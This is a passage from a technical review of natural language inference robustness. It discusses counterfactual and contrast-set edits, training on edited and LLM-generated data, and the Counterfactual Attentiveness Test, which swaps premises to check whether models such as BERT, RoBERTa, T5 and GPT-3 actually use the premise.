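The RoBERTa model in the 2022 test averaged 73% on similar premise edits, 19 points higher than BERT. Both models were trained on nearly all of SNLI, so the amount of training data does not explain the difference.

The choice of model explains part of the difference. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned four networks on the same 20,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on the crowd edits. BERT-base scored 61.3%, BERT-large 66.8%, RoBERTa-base 68.3% and RoBERTa-large 73.6%. RoBERTa-base, the model that Srikanth and Rudinger used, was seven points ahead of BERT-base on the edits but only three points ahead on ordinary SNLI. Seven points is only a rough estimate of how much the better model contributed in 2022, because these scores combine premise and hypothesis edits and the training set was small.

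Reporting the best of five runs probably added little to the scores. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI pairs with five random seeds. On six sets of edited pairs, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.2 and 2.3 points. With that much variation, the best of five runs would beat the average by less than three points, and probably by even less with the full training set.

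A researcher wrote the 2022 edits, and they might be clearer than a crowd worker's. Nobody has compared the two kinds of edits on SNLI, but Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit the same 488 test film reviews that the crowd workers had edited. All four networks that Wen and colleagues trained on plain sentiment data scored one to five points lower on the expert edits than on the crowd edits. If the same holds for SNLI, using an expert editor would have lowered RoBERTa's score.

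The choice of items should also have lowered accuracy on the 2022 test. Kaushik and colleagues edited a random sample, whereas the 2022 test used only examples that a simple model had solved, so its hypotheses contained misleading clues more often. Those examples might have been clearer in other ways, but no experiment has checked this. No one has tested whether the size of the edits matters, either. Crowd workers had to avoid unnecessary changes, while the 2022 edits often replaced the whole scene, and a model may detect a large change more easily than a single altered word. Label noise was similar in the two sets. About half of the 19 points therefore has no tested explanation.

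### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues wanted such edits to become a standard part of every test set. They recommended that dataset builders make small changes to some of their own test examples, usually changing the correct label, because the builders know best what the dataset should measure. At one to three minutes per edit, a thousand edits take about a week of work. The editors should not look at a model's predictions while editing, since that would bias the edits toward that model's weaknesses.

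The formal definition starts from a test example $x$ and a distance $d$ between inputs. The *local decision boundary* around $x$ is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels,

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}.$$

A *contrast set* $C(x)$ is any sample from this set, usually one in which $y'$ differs from the label of $x$. Gardner and colleagues do not specify $d$ or $\epsilon$, so in practice the editor judges which changes are small enough.

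A model is *consistent* on a contrast set if it labels every example in the set correctly, including the original example in the published scores. Its consistency score is the share of sets on which it does this. If a model labels 9 of 12 examples correctly across four contrast sets, each with an original and two edits, its accuracy is 75%. Its consistency is also 75% if all three errors fall in one set, but only 25% if they fall in three different sets. A model whose predictions never change after label-changing edits has a consistency of zero.

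The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art on each:

| Dataset and task | What the editors changed | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photos? | Sentence or photo | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | Review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | News text | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
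| UD English: grammatical parsing | Noun phrase next to a preposition | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | Claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP: questions involving numbers | Question, sometimes passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| QUOREF: questions about who is meant | Question or passage | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a cause to a new situation | Background or situation, sometimes question | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
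| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | Question | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often? | Context, with answers adjusted | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The metrics vary between datasets, so the rows aren't comparable. None of the ten is an NLI dataset. The edits most similar to premise edits are in PERSPECTRUM, ROPES and MC-TACO, where the editors mostly changed the context. Some edits in DROP, QUOREF and NLVR2 also changed the context, by altering the passage or replacing a photo. In BoolQ, the editors changed only the question.

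People lost much less accuracy than the models did. The researchers took the tests themselves on four of the datasets, and nobody was tested on edits they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (compared with 9.6 for the model), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on QUOREF (15.1). The QUOREF edits may have been harder than the original questions, which could account for nearly half of the model's loss on that dataset.

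For tasks with two possible answers and one edit per example, the published scores also show how often a model failed to react to an edit. If the edit reverses the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer to both versions is right on exactly one of them. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the originals, $b$ the accuracy on the edits and $c$ the consistency. The share of pairs with an unchanged answer is then

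$$s = a + b - 2c.$$

In the PERSPECTRUM edits, a claim such as "Should uniforms be worn at school" becomes one about banning uniforms, while the argument stays the same. RoBERTa kept its answer for about 18% of the edited claims (0.903 + 0.857 − 2 × 0.788) and changed it for roughly four out of five, provided that its accuracy on the original test set also holds for the examples that were edited. BERT kept its answer for 22% of the edited film reviews.

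The parser's share was 76%. In a sentence about demanding talks with local commanders, for example, it had to decide whether "with" attaches to "demanded" or to "talks". The editors changed the end of the sentence to "with great urgency", which changes the correct attachment from "talks" to "demanded". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser picks an attachment based on the three words up to the preposition and almost never revises it based on what follows. Critics feared this pattern in NLI models, and it occurred here in a parser of the same design as one that scores 95.7% on the standard English benchmark.

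### Training on the edits

Kaushik and colleagues collected their edits partly to train better models. With the training set held at 8,300 pairs, including edits raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, ten points higher than BERT achieved with 500,000 original pairs. Its accuracy on original pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

The edits also made the hypothesis alone less useful for predicting the label. The hypothesis-only network scored 44.0% on original pairs when trained on hypotheses from the combined set, down from 69.0% when trained on those from all of SNLI. Some of that drop comes from having less data, since the same network scored 60.2% when trained on 8,300 original hypotheses. The edits therefore account for about 16 of the 25 points.

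The edits work by pairing the same clue with different labels. In the combined data, each original hypothesis occurs three times, once with each label, so a hypothesis-only model can't learn to predict the label from it. Each revised hypothesis has a single label and can still contain a clue. If the revised premises are used without their originals, each hypothesis appears only with the two labels it did not originally have, so the clue becomes evidence against the original label. This may be why BERT scored only 50.6% on original pairs after training on 3,300 revised premises, compared with 72.2% after training on half as many originals.

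A model might also learn to recognize edited text and apply different rules to it. To check this, the researchers trained classifiers to tell originals from revisions. On film reviews, BERT was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In SNLI, two thirds of the examples were revisions, so always answering "revised" would score 66.7%. BERT scored 64.8% on premise edits and 69.7% on hypothesis edits, so there is little sign of this problem in SNLI.

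The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote both the training edits and the test set used to measure the improvement on revised premises. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used other test sets. They trained RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 pairs of the combined set, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the roughly 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten kinds of text, the model trained on the combined set did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

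One reason may be that the edited data lacks variety, because an edited sentence mostly repeats the original. The set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues argue that if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data, though they still recommend them for testing.

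MultiNLI is an imperfect test of whether a model uses the premise, because its hypotheses contain clues to the label, and a model that relied on those clues less could score lower. Results on its hard examples, where a hypothesis-only model fails, are more informative. When Chen and colleagues added the crowd edits to 100,000 SNLI training pairs, RoBERTa-large's accuracy barely changed even on the hard examples, rising from 78.0% to 79.0% in one half of MultiNLI and falling from 79.1% to 79.0% in the other.

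### Edits that cover only some core features

Joshi and He offer an explanation for these disappointing results, starting with a simple linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has core features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is always the same, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to the label may change in new data:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2 I).$$

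A linear model $w^\top x$ trained by least squares puts weight on both, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

An ideal edit flips the label and moves the core features to where they would typically be for the new label, a shift of $-2y\mu_r$. It leaves $x_s$ alone. With originals and edits together, the spurious features go equally often with either label, so their correlation with the label disappears. Least squares then gives the weights

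$$w = [\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r,\; 0],$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance matrix of the core features. The model has learned to ignore the spurious features, though no one had to say what they were.

This requires the edits to change *all* the core features. Suppose that there are two groups, $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$, and that editors change only the first. The second group then also goes equally often with either label, exactly like the spurious features, and its weight becomes zero as well:

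$$w = [\Sigma_{r1}^{-1}\mu_{r1},\; 0,\; 0].$$

In the paper's example, two children are eating a pizza in the premise, and an edit changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. From this pair, a model can learn that only the verb matters. It would then miss a contradiction in which "two children" becomes "three children".

Incomplete edits can therefore be worse than none. Joshi and He measure a model's error as its average squared difference from the ideal model, on data where the spurious features are uninformative. They set all variances to 1 and give $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ length 1. Let $m = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$, the share of the core signal that the edits cover. Without any edits, the error is 1/6. The paper states that incomplete edits do worse than this when $m$ is below about 0.767, but the proof omits the covariance between the edited and unedited core features, which isn't zero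 because both depend on the label. With that term included, the error after incomplete edits is

$$\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)},$$

which exceeds 1/6 when $m$ is below 0.5. The main conclusion survives the correction: edits that cover less than half of the core signal do more harm than good in this model.

To see whether real edits behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words, or changing a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on other insertions, against 74.9% for the ordinary model. But it scored 67.8% on single-word replacements, against 75.2%, and 55.0% on negation edits, against 69.3%, though the negation test had just 80 examples. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, generalized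 much better to other edit types.

The harm depended on edits making up half of the training data. In a larger set of 7,000 examples with 10% edits, the model trained with insertions did as well on negation as the ordinary model. Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose as the researchers included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples.

The crowd edits also introduced new clues. Huang and colleagues had found that training on the edits hurt RoBERTa on a test that appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the correct label. They suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Joshi and He confirmed that, among hypotheses with a negation word, contradictions were even more common in the edited data than in the originals. On the same kind of test, RoBERTa scored 49.6% after training on edits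 and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs.

The revised premises can't have caused the extra negation clue, because together with the originals they pair every hypothesis with all three labels equally often. The clue must come from the revised hypotheses, where workers could again make a contradiction by adding "not". This is a reason to edit the premise for training as well as testing.

### Edits written by language models

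Chen and colleagues did this on a large scale with GPT-3. Their program splits a premise into phrases, blanks out one phrase at a time and asks GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a new label. Simple rules then remove fillings that use common negation words or copy too much of the hypothesis. Finally, a second model trained on NLI, the teacher, keeps an edit only if the new premise $P'$ makes the new label $l'$ much more probable than the old premise $P$ did:

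$$\Delta_{l'} = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H).$$

This produced about 75,000 examples. Human annotators chose the intended label for 83.1% of a sample, about the same rate as for the crowd edits. The generated edits varied far more in wording than the crowd edits did.

They trained RoBERTa-large on 100,000 SNLI pairs, with and without edits, and measured how often it got both the original and the edited version of an example right:

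| Training data | Crowd edits | Edits of hard SNLI examples | Edits of WANLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 SNLI pairs | 59.1 | 51.1 | 39.3 |
| With 8,330 crowd-written additions | 63.6 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| With about 65,000 generated additions | 64.1 | 60.3 | 47.7 |

WANLI is an NLI dataset that GPT-3 wrote and people labeled. The generated edits look much better in the last two columns, but GPT-3 also wrote the edits in those test sets, which people labeled. On the crowd edits, which GPT-3 did not write, roughly eight times as many additions gave almost the same result. But the gains don't seem to come from quantity alone. On hard MultiNLI examples, the model with generated edits scored 80.5% and 80.2% in the two halves, while RoBERTa-large trained on all 549,000 SNLI pairs scored 78.5% and 78.2%.

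Wen and colleagues used a smaller generator, T5, and let it edit either sentence. A classifier trained on SNLI found the words that most affected its prediction, T5 replaced them to suit a new label, and the classifier discarded edits that it didn't give that label. Training on the remaining edits raised BERT-base's average from 60.4% to 68.4% across six test sets from outside SNLI or with unusual examples. The gain was smaller for better models (3.2 points for RoBERTa-large and 1.5 for RoBERTa-base). For both RoBERTa models, crowd edits gave nearly the same average as generated ones.

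Both methods depend on a filter that may have learned the same clues. If the teacher still follows the clue after a good edit, it will reject that edit, so the filter may remove the examples that would most help a model that relies on clues. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) tests the choice of labeling model by fine-tuning BERT on 500 examples and their generated edits with labels from several judges.

Larger edits can also be useful. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had GPT-2 rewrite sentences from film reviews freely, as long as it kept the main things they mention. Models trained on these rewrites did better than models trained on the crowd edits in most tests with other kinds of reviews and posts. This fits the idea that small edits cover too few core features, though the task was sentiment, which has no premise for a model to use or ignore.

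Recent projects have kept the basic method but generate the edits more simply. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* prompts a language model to make a minimal edit to the premise for a given target label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. *SALAD* (2025) also uses a simple prompt, but only turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa. It leaves out neutral, the label involved in the hardest edits of the 2022 test.

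Most of this research trains small classifiers. *COFFEQA* (2026), which applies the approach to question answering, notes that fine-tuning large language models on such edits has received little attention. Better generators have not made the benefits reliable either. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained models on edits generated in several languages and tested them on edits that people had labeled. On XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset, adding the generated edits to the training data made the models less robust in English and more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Joshi and He had found similarly mixed results in English. Crowd edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and with more examples, ordinary pairs worked better.

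## Replacing the premise automatically

When a language model writes the edits and a trained filter selects them, the filter's shortcuts can influence which edits are kept. Elazar and colleagues instead replaced each premise with one from another example in the same dataset, which requires neither a language model nor a filter. They assumed that two sentences paired at random would be unrelated, so the correct label should be neutral whatever it was before.

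Elazar and colleagues call this the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT). They first posted it in November 2023 and revised it in October 2024. Because CAT doesn't require newly written examples, they could test many more models than Srikanth and Rudinger had, on ten datasets covering inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images.

### How the test works

In one of the paper's examples, the premise is "The other men shuffled" and the hypothesis is "The other men were shuffled around". The test replaces the premise with "The dog barked", which is unrelated to the hypothesis. A model that predicted entailment for the original pair should now predict a different label.

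The procedure for NLI is:

1. Run the full-input model on every example in the development set.
2. Keep the examples for which it predicts entailment or contradiction, whether or not the prediction is correct.
3. Give each remaining hypothesis the premise of a randomly chosen example from the same set.
4. Run the model on the new pairs and compute the share of predictions that changed.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 five times and average the five shares.

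Step 2 drops the neutral predictions because a random premise would normally leave them correct. If $f(C_i, T_i)$ is the model's prediction for example $i$, $S$ is the set of examples kept in step 2, and $C'_i$ is the new premise, then the score for one round is

$$A = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[f(C'_i, T_i) \neq f(C_i, T_i)\right].$$

Suppose a development set has ten examples and the model predicts neutral for four of them. Each of the other six gets a new premise in each of five rounds. If the model changes its prediction for 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4 of the six, its attentiveness is 22/30, or 73%. The paper also gives a standard deviation across the five rounds, usually well under one point for the fine-tuned models. This measures only the variation from the random choice of premises, not the variation from retraining the model.

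A model that ignores the premise scores zero, but one that guesses at random among three labels scores 67%, because its answer changes two thirds of the time and the test has no label-preserving control to catch this. Elazar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ordinary accuracy alongside attentiveness.

They also describe the score both as the share of predictions that change and as accuracy on the new pairs. These are the same with two labels, but with three, a switch from entailment to contradiction counts as a change even though it isn't the correct answer.

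### Whether the correct label changes

To check their assumption, Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 random pairs from each dataset and judged whether the model's original prediction had become wrong. It had in all 50 pairs for six of the ten datasets, in 98% for two others, and in 96% and 92% for the two visual ones. (With no exceptions among 50 pairs, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 6%.)

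The assumption failed for SNLI, where neutral was the correct label for only 70% of the 50 pairs the researchers inspected, so they left the dataset out. One pair combined a premise about a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard with a hypothesis about a person in a hat walking over rough ground with a big bag. The researchers labeled it a contradiction because an SNLI annotator would take the man and the person to be the same. SNLI's captions mention a small range of things, and "man", "woman", "boy" and "people" recur often.

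Bowman and colleagues had foreseen that SNLI's same-scene rule could have odd results. They noted that under such a rule, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today".

Dropping SNLI entirely may have been unnecessary. In the chalkboard example, the original label was entailment, so the correct label changed, though not to neutral. Contradictions are the serious problem, because a random caption about another man will often contradict the hypothesis again. Elazar and colleagues could have kept the SNLI examples for which the model predicted entailment and counted any other answer as a change.

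### Results on text

Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned twelve text models, the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and three variants of T5. They also trained the same networks on one part of the input to measure the clues in each dataset. The table gives the best of these one-part scores as points above the majority class, and the range of attentiveness across the full-input models that had learned the task:

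| Dataset and task | Best one-part model, points above majority | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE: does a text entail a hypothesis? (two labels) | 10.5 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI: inference, three labels | 7.4 | 97.8–99.8 |
| MultiNLI: inference, three labels | 26.3 | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 15.6 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS: are two sentences with similar words paraphrases? | 2.8 | 78.7–100 |
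| SQuAD 2.0: questions about a passage | 65.1 | 97.6–99.5 |
| NewsQA: questions about a news story | 68.0 | 98.9–99.7 |
| DuoRC: questions about a film plot | – | 96.5–98.2 |

After the swap, the expected answer is "not a paraphrase" for paraphrases and "no answer" for reading comprehension, whose datasets allow that answer. The paper gives no majority baseline for DuoRC.

The lowest score on MultiNLI, 46.9%, came from T5-1.1-base (the paper's text attributes it to the large version). That model had barely learned the task, since its ordinary accuracy was 60.9%, only a few points above the 56.4% that the same network reached on hypotheses alone. The other eleven models scored between 64.3% and 81.8%, so they kept their original label for 18% to 36% of the hypotheses after the premise was replaced with an irrelevant one.

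Because step 2 depends on each model's predictions, the models were tested on slightly different sets of examples. Elazar and colleagues repeated the comparison on examples where the models had originally made the same prediction. The MultiNLI scores fell by 3.5 to 5.1 points, but the ranking hardly changed.

### What the strength of the clues predicts

Elazar and colleagues conclude from these results that weak clues in a dataset are associated with high attentiveness, but that strong clues don't predict low attentiveness. By their measure, MultiNLI and the reading comprehension datasets both have strong clues, yet only the models trained on MultiNLI often kept their answers.

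The reading comprehension figures are weak support for this. To train a question-only model, the researchers inserted the answer at a random place in an unrelated passage. A model may find the answer only because it doesn't fit the text around it. On NewsQA, the best question-only model scored 96.8%, while no model with the real passage scored above 66.0%. Clues in the questions can't explain that difference, since the models with the real passage had the same questions. The two scores come from different tasks, and the one with the planted answer was much easier.

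High attentiveness is also less impressive on these datasets than on MultiNLI. BERT and similar models answer by selecting a span of the passage, and a random passage seldom contains the old answer, so such a model will almost always pass if any change of answer counts. A score of 98% means more if only a change to "no answer" counts.

The question pairs in QQP are better evidence. A model that sees only one of the two questions can beat always guessing the majority class by up to 15.6 points, yet the models trained on both questions changed their prediction at least 97% of the time.

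Low attentiveness can also occur without a clue in a single sentence. On PAWS, RoBERTa-large did no better than the majority class when it saw only one sentence, so it found nothing in that sentence to rely on. Its accuracy with both sentences was 95.7%. Yet when one sentence in each pair it had labeled a paraphrase was replaced with an unrelated one, it kept the label for 21% of the pairs. BERT-large did so for 14% and RoBERTa-base for 20%. All PAWS pairs share most of their words, so a pair of unrelated sentences is unlike anything in the training data, and some models may give arbitrary answers.

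The same may be true of MultiNLI. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (2023) points out that even in its neutral pairs, the two sentences are closely related. In one pair, the premise thanks a donor on behalf of every student who will benefit from a gift, and the hypothesis puts the number of students in the hundreds. A model trained on such pairs has learned that a neutral hypothesis is on the same subject as the premise but adds information. It may have seen few or no pairs with different subjects. Hase and colleagues' objection to blanked-out input therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because each sentence is ordinary on its own.

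This could also explain why, in five of the six model families, the large version was more accurate on MultiNLI than the base version but less attentive. DeBERTa-large had the highest accuracy, 91.3%, but its attentiveness was 68.6%, compared with 78.8% for DeBERTa-base. On hypotheses alone, DeBERTa-large reached 61.1% accuracy, so the full-input model must use the premise on a large share of examples, though it could still fall back on the hypothesis when the premise doesn't help.

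The WANLI results are the main evidence that unfamiliar pairs do not explain everything. WANLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI but much weaker clues, and models trained on it changed their predictions nearly every time. However, the datasets differ in other ways, including how often the most common label appears (48% in WANLI and 35% in MultiNLI). If WANLI's most common label is neutral, training on WANLI would push models toward the answer this test expects.

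RTE is less informative. It has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" count as the same answer, and a model that mistakes an unrelated premise for a contradiction is still marked correct. Its one-part score may also measure performance on the premise rather than the hypothesis, because the appendix says that the RTE models were given "sentence1", which is the premise in the usual version of the dataset.

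The paper doesn't report how many of the unchanged MultiNLI predictions were contradictions and how many were entailments. If most were contradictions, the models might be treating unrelated sentences as incompatible, much as SNLI's annotators do. Unchanged entailments would be harder to justify, because no reading of "The dog barked" entails anything about the men.

### Results on images

The visual tests used two models, BLIP and ViLT, and replaced either the image or the text. On NLVR2, where the model decides whether a sentence is true of two photos, the scores were almost the same whichever part was replaced, with all four between 93% and 96%.

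On VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures, BLIP changed its answer for 65.1% of replaced images and 89.6% of replaced questions, and ViLT for 63.6% and 89.3%. The paper says that the models "are more attentive to the images, than to the texts", but by its own definition these results show the opposite, because the models kept the same answer more often when the image was replaced than when the question was. This reading also fits the results for models given only one part of the input. With only the image, they did about as well as always giving the most common answer (24%), while with only the question they reached 40% or more.

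Part of the gap comes from the test. In the manual check, 4 of 25 image swaps left the original answer correct, mostly on yes-or-no questions where the answer was still "no", while none of the 25 question swaps did. If those rates held for the whole dataset, a perfect model would score 84% on image swaps and 100% on question swaps. BLIP would then be 19 points short on image swaps and 10 short on question swaps. The gap would be smaller but in the same direction, though 25 swaps of each kind are too few for a precise correction.

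A random image usually shows a different scene, and smaller changes can be much harder for a model to follow. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 197 pairs of pictures, in which an edit changes the usual number of something, such as an animal's legs. Qwen-3B, a small model, counted correctly in 138 of the unedited pictures, but in 131 of those cases it gave the same answer after the edit. The test used a different model and deliberately difficult questions, so the result isn't an error rate for VQA, but it shows why a model might pass a test with random images and still miss a change that decides the answer.

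### Examples in the prompt

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Each *tuple* of demonstrations contains one example per label, so three tuples from MultiNLI make nine examples. GPT-3 (the version called text-davinci-003) became more accurate with more demonstrations, but less attentive:

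| Demonstration tuples | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

Nearly all of the change came with the first tuple. The researchers report that GPT-3's attentiveness declined on WANLI too, although its accuracy there stayed at about 58%. On RTE and PAWS, its attentiveness was at least 99.5% with any number of demonstrations.

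Elazar and colleagues suggest that contamination may explain this result. GPT-3 may have seen MultiNLI during training and memorized its labels, which would raise its accuracy on the original pairs and make it repeat the old label when the premise changed. But GPT-3 had the same training when it scored 92.9% without demonstrations. For this explanation to hold, the demonstrations must have prompted it to recall the dataset, and the researchers did not test this.

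Later evidence from other models goes against the idea. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorization in the eight language models they tested on items with missing or shuffled words. For OLMo, whose training data are public, they could search for the benchmark text directly. They found the premise for 21% of MultiNLI items, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses. If exposure helped, models should have handled damaged items better when the premises appeared in the data. Seven of 80 such comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, when chance alone would produce about four. The average difference across all 80 was close to zero. GPT-3 was not among the eight models, and none of these experiments replaced the premise with another one, so contamination is neither confirmed nor ruled out for GPT-3.

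Two simpler explanations are possible. The prompt's instructions define neutral as neither following from the premise nor disagreeing with it, which covers unrelated sentences. The neutral pairs in the MultiNLI demonstrations are closely related, and GPT-3 may have adopted this narrower meaning. GPT-3 may also have chosen neutral too readily without demonstrations, which would lower its accuracy and raise its attentiveness, since the test counts a change to neutral as attentive. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-3 chose each label, so neither explanation can be checked against its figures.

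A model can have both high accuracy and high attentiveness on MultiNLI. Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 trained on 1,836 tasks with written instructions, had an accuracy of 89.5% and an attentiveness of 98.9% with no demonstrations. T5-large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, had nearly the same accuracy (89.3%) but an attentiveness of only 71.5%.

Fine-tuning on MultiNLI alone may cause some of this difference, but the evidence is mixed. Flan-T5's instruction training included MultiNLI among many other tasks. After further fine-tuning on MultiNLI alone, the large version's attentiveness score fell from 94.8% to 77.1%, while the smaller Flan-T5-base's score rose from 66.5% to 81.8%.

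### Training on mismatched pairs

A model can learn to pass the test if its training data include examples with random premises. For each training example not labeled neutral, Elazar and colleagues added a copy with a random premise and labeled it neutral. This made MultiNLI's training set about two thirds larger. T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

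For GPT-3, the researchers put mismatched pairs among the demonstrations, but this worked less well. Attentiveness rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the starting attentiveness as 62.0%.) Adding the pairs also raised the share of neutral demonstrations, so the researchers ran a control with four ordinary tuples in which half of the examples were neutral. Accuracy was 78.1% and attentiveness 69.3%. The additional neutral examples therefore account for a small part of the gain in attentiveness, and the loss of accuracy must come from the mismatched pairs.

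It isn't clear what T5-large learned. Random pairs are easy to recognize because the two sentences seldom share any important words. A model could answer "neutral" when the sentences have no topic in common and otherwise go by the clue in the hypothesis. That model would get nearly every mismatched pair right without drawing any inferences. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, it would do about as well as a hypothesis-only model, roughly 60%.

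T5-large does more than that, since its accuracy is 89.3%, but it was that accurate before the extra training too. The new pairs may have taught it only to recognize unrelated sentences, without changing how it handles related ones. One could check this by testing the model on label-changing edits, where the new premise is still about the same subject as the hypothesis, but Elazar and colleagues did not. They do warn that a model relying on shared words could score almost perfectly on their test and fail on others, such as the one in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019).

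The extra pairs also leave part of the original clue intact. Each hypothesis that used to appear only with contradiction now also appears with neutral, but still never with entailment. The crowd edits by Kaushik and colleagues, in contrast, covered all three labels.

*On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes an earlier method that uses random premises without assigning the new pairs a label. The model has separate components for reading the premise and the hypothesis. For a fraction of the training examples, the method swaps in a random premise and reverses the training signal to the hypothesis component. Training then makes the original label harder to predict instead of easier, so the component should learn to discard the clue. This method, too, assumes that the original label is wrong for the new pair, which the paper notes is sometimes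 untrue.

### "Something is happening"

In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening." They used 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI examples, following Gururangan and colleagues' division, and measured how often a model still predicted the original label. Here a high score is bad, because the new premise gives no reason to prefer that label.

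Ignatev and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model that someone else had fine-tuned for inference. With the real premises, it was right on 98.9% of the easy examples and 83.1% of the hard ones. With the empty premise, it gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy examples and 28.1% of the hard ones. They use the 23.3-point difference between these last two figures to measure how much the model relies on the hypothesis.

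A perfect model's score is a better standard for these results than the 33% expected from random guessing, which the paper uses. "Something is happening" leaves almost every hypothesis undecided, so a perfect model would nearly always answer neutral and would match the original label only where that label was already neutral. The paper's accuracies for each label imply that 88 of the easy examples and 70 of the hard ones were originally neutral, so a perfect model would score about 32% on the easy set and 25% on the hard set. RoBERTa scored 19 points above this on the easy set and three or four points above it on the hard set. About seven points of the 23.3-point gap between the sets reflect the larger share of neutral examples in the easy set. The remaining 16 are still good evidence that RoBERTa uses clues in the hypothesis when the premise is uninformative.

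However, RoBERTa no longer predicted the original label on nearly half of the easy examples. The simple classifier that sorted the examples gets all the easy ones right, by definition, using the hypothesis alone. RoBERTa evidently doesn't follow the same rule, even without a useful premise.

Ignatev and colleagues designed the test to compare RoBERTa with their own system, in which DALL-E 3 draws the premise and GPT-4o judges the hypothesis from the picture. That system scored 45.5% on easy examples and 37.0% on hard ones, a difference of 8.5 points. But it mostly answered "contradiction", so the small difference doesn't mean that it recognized an empty premise. A picture of "something happening" also has to show something specific, which makes the premise informative again.

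A label-changing edit makes the premise conflict with the clue, whereas replacing the premise with "Something is happening" only removes the evidence. As with Tsuchiya's blanked-out premises, a model might rely on the clue when the premise is uninformative but still follow any premise that determines the label.

### Random premises compared with hand-written ones

Random replacement takes much less work than editing by hand. Srikanth and Rudinger had to write and check every edit themselves. Elazar and colleagues could use every suitable example in a development set five times, and they only had to check 50 pairs per dataset by hand.

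However, the new pairs are less realistic. Hand-written edits keep the premise and hypothesis related, as they are in SNLI, but random premises don't, so some of the errors may come from this mismatch.

Random pairs should also be easier than hand edits. A hand edit like the ox in the Sahara takes some inference, or at least a learned link between words, whereas a random pair only requires the model to detect that the sentences are about different things. Yet RoBERTa-base scored 73.4% on random MultiNLI pairs and 73% on the hand-edited SNLI premises. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the datasets differ and only one particular new label counted as correct for the hand edits. But if an unrelated premise is as easy to detect as it seems, 73.4% is a poor result, and unfamiliar input is one of the likelier reasons for it.

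The test leaves out neutral predictions, so it also can't detect the most obvious weakness from 2022, when RoBERTa followed only 42% of the edits that changed the correct label from neutral to entailment.

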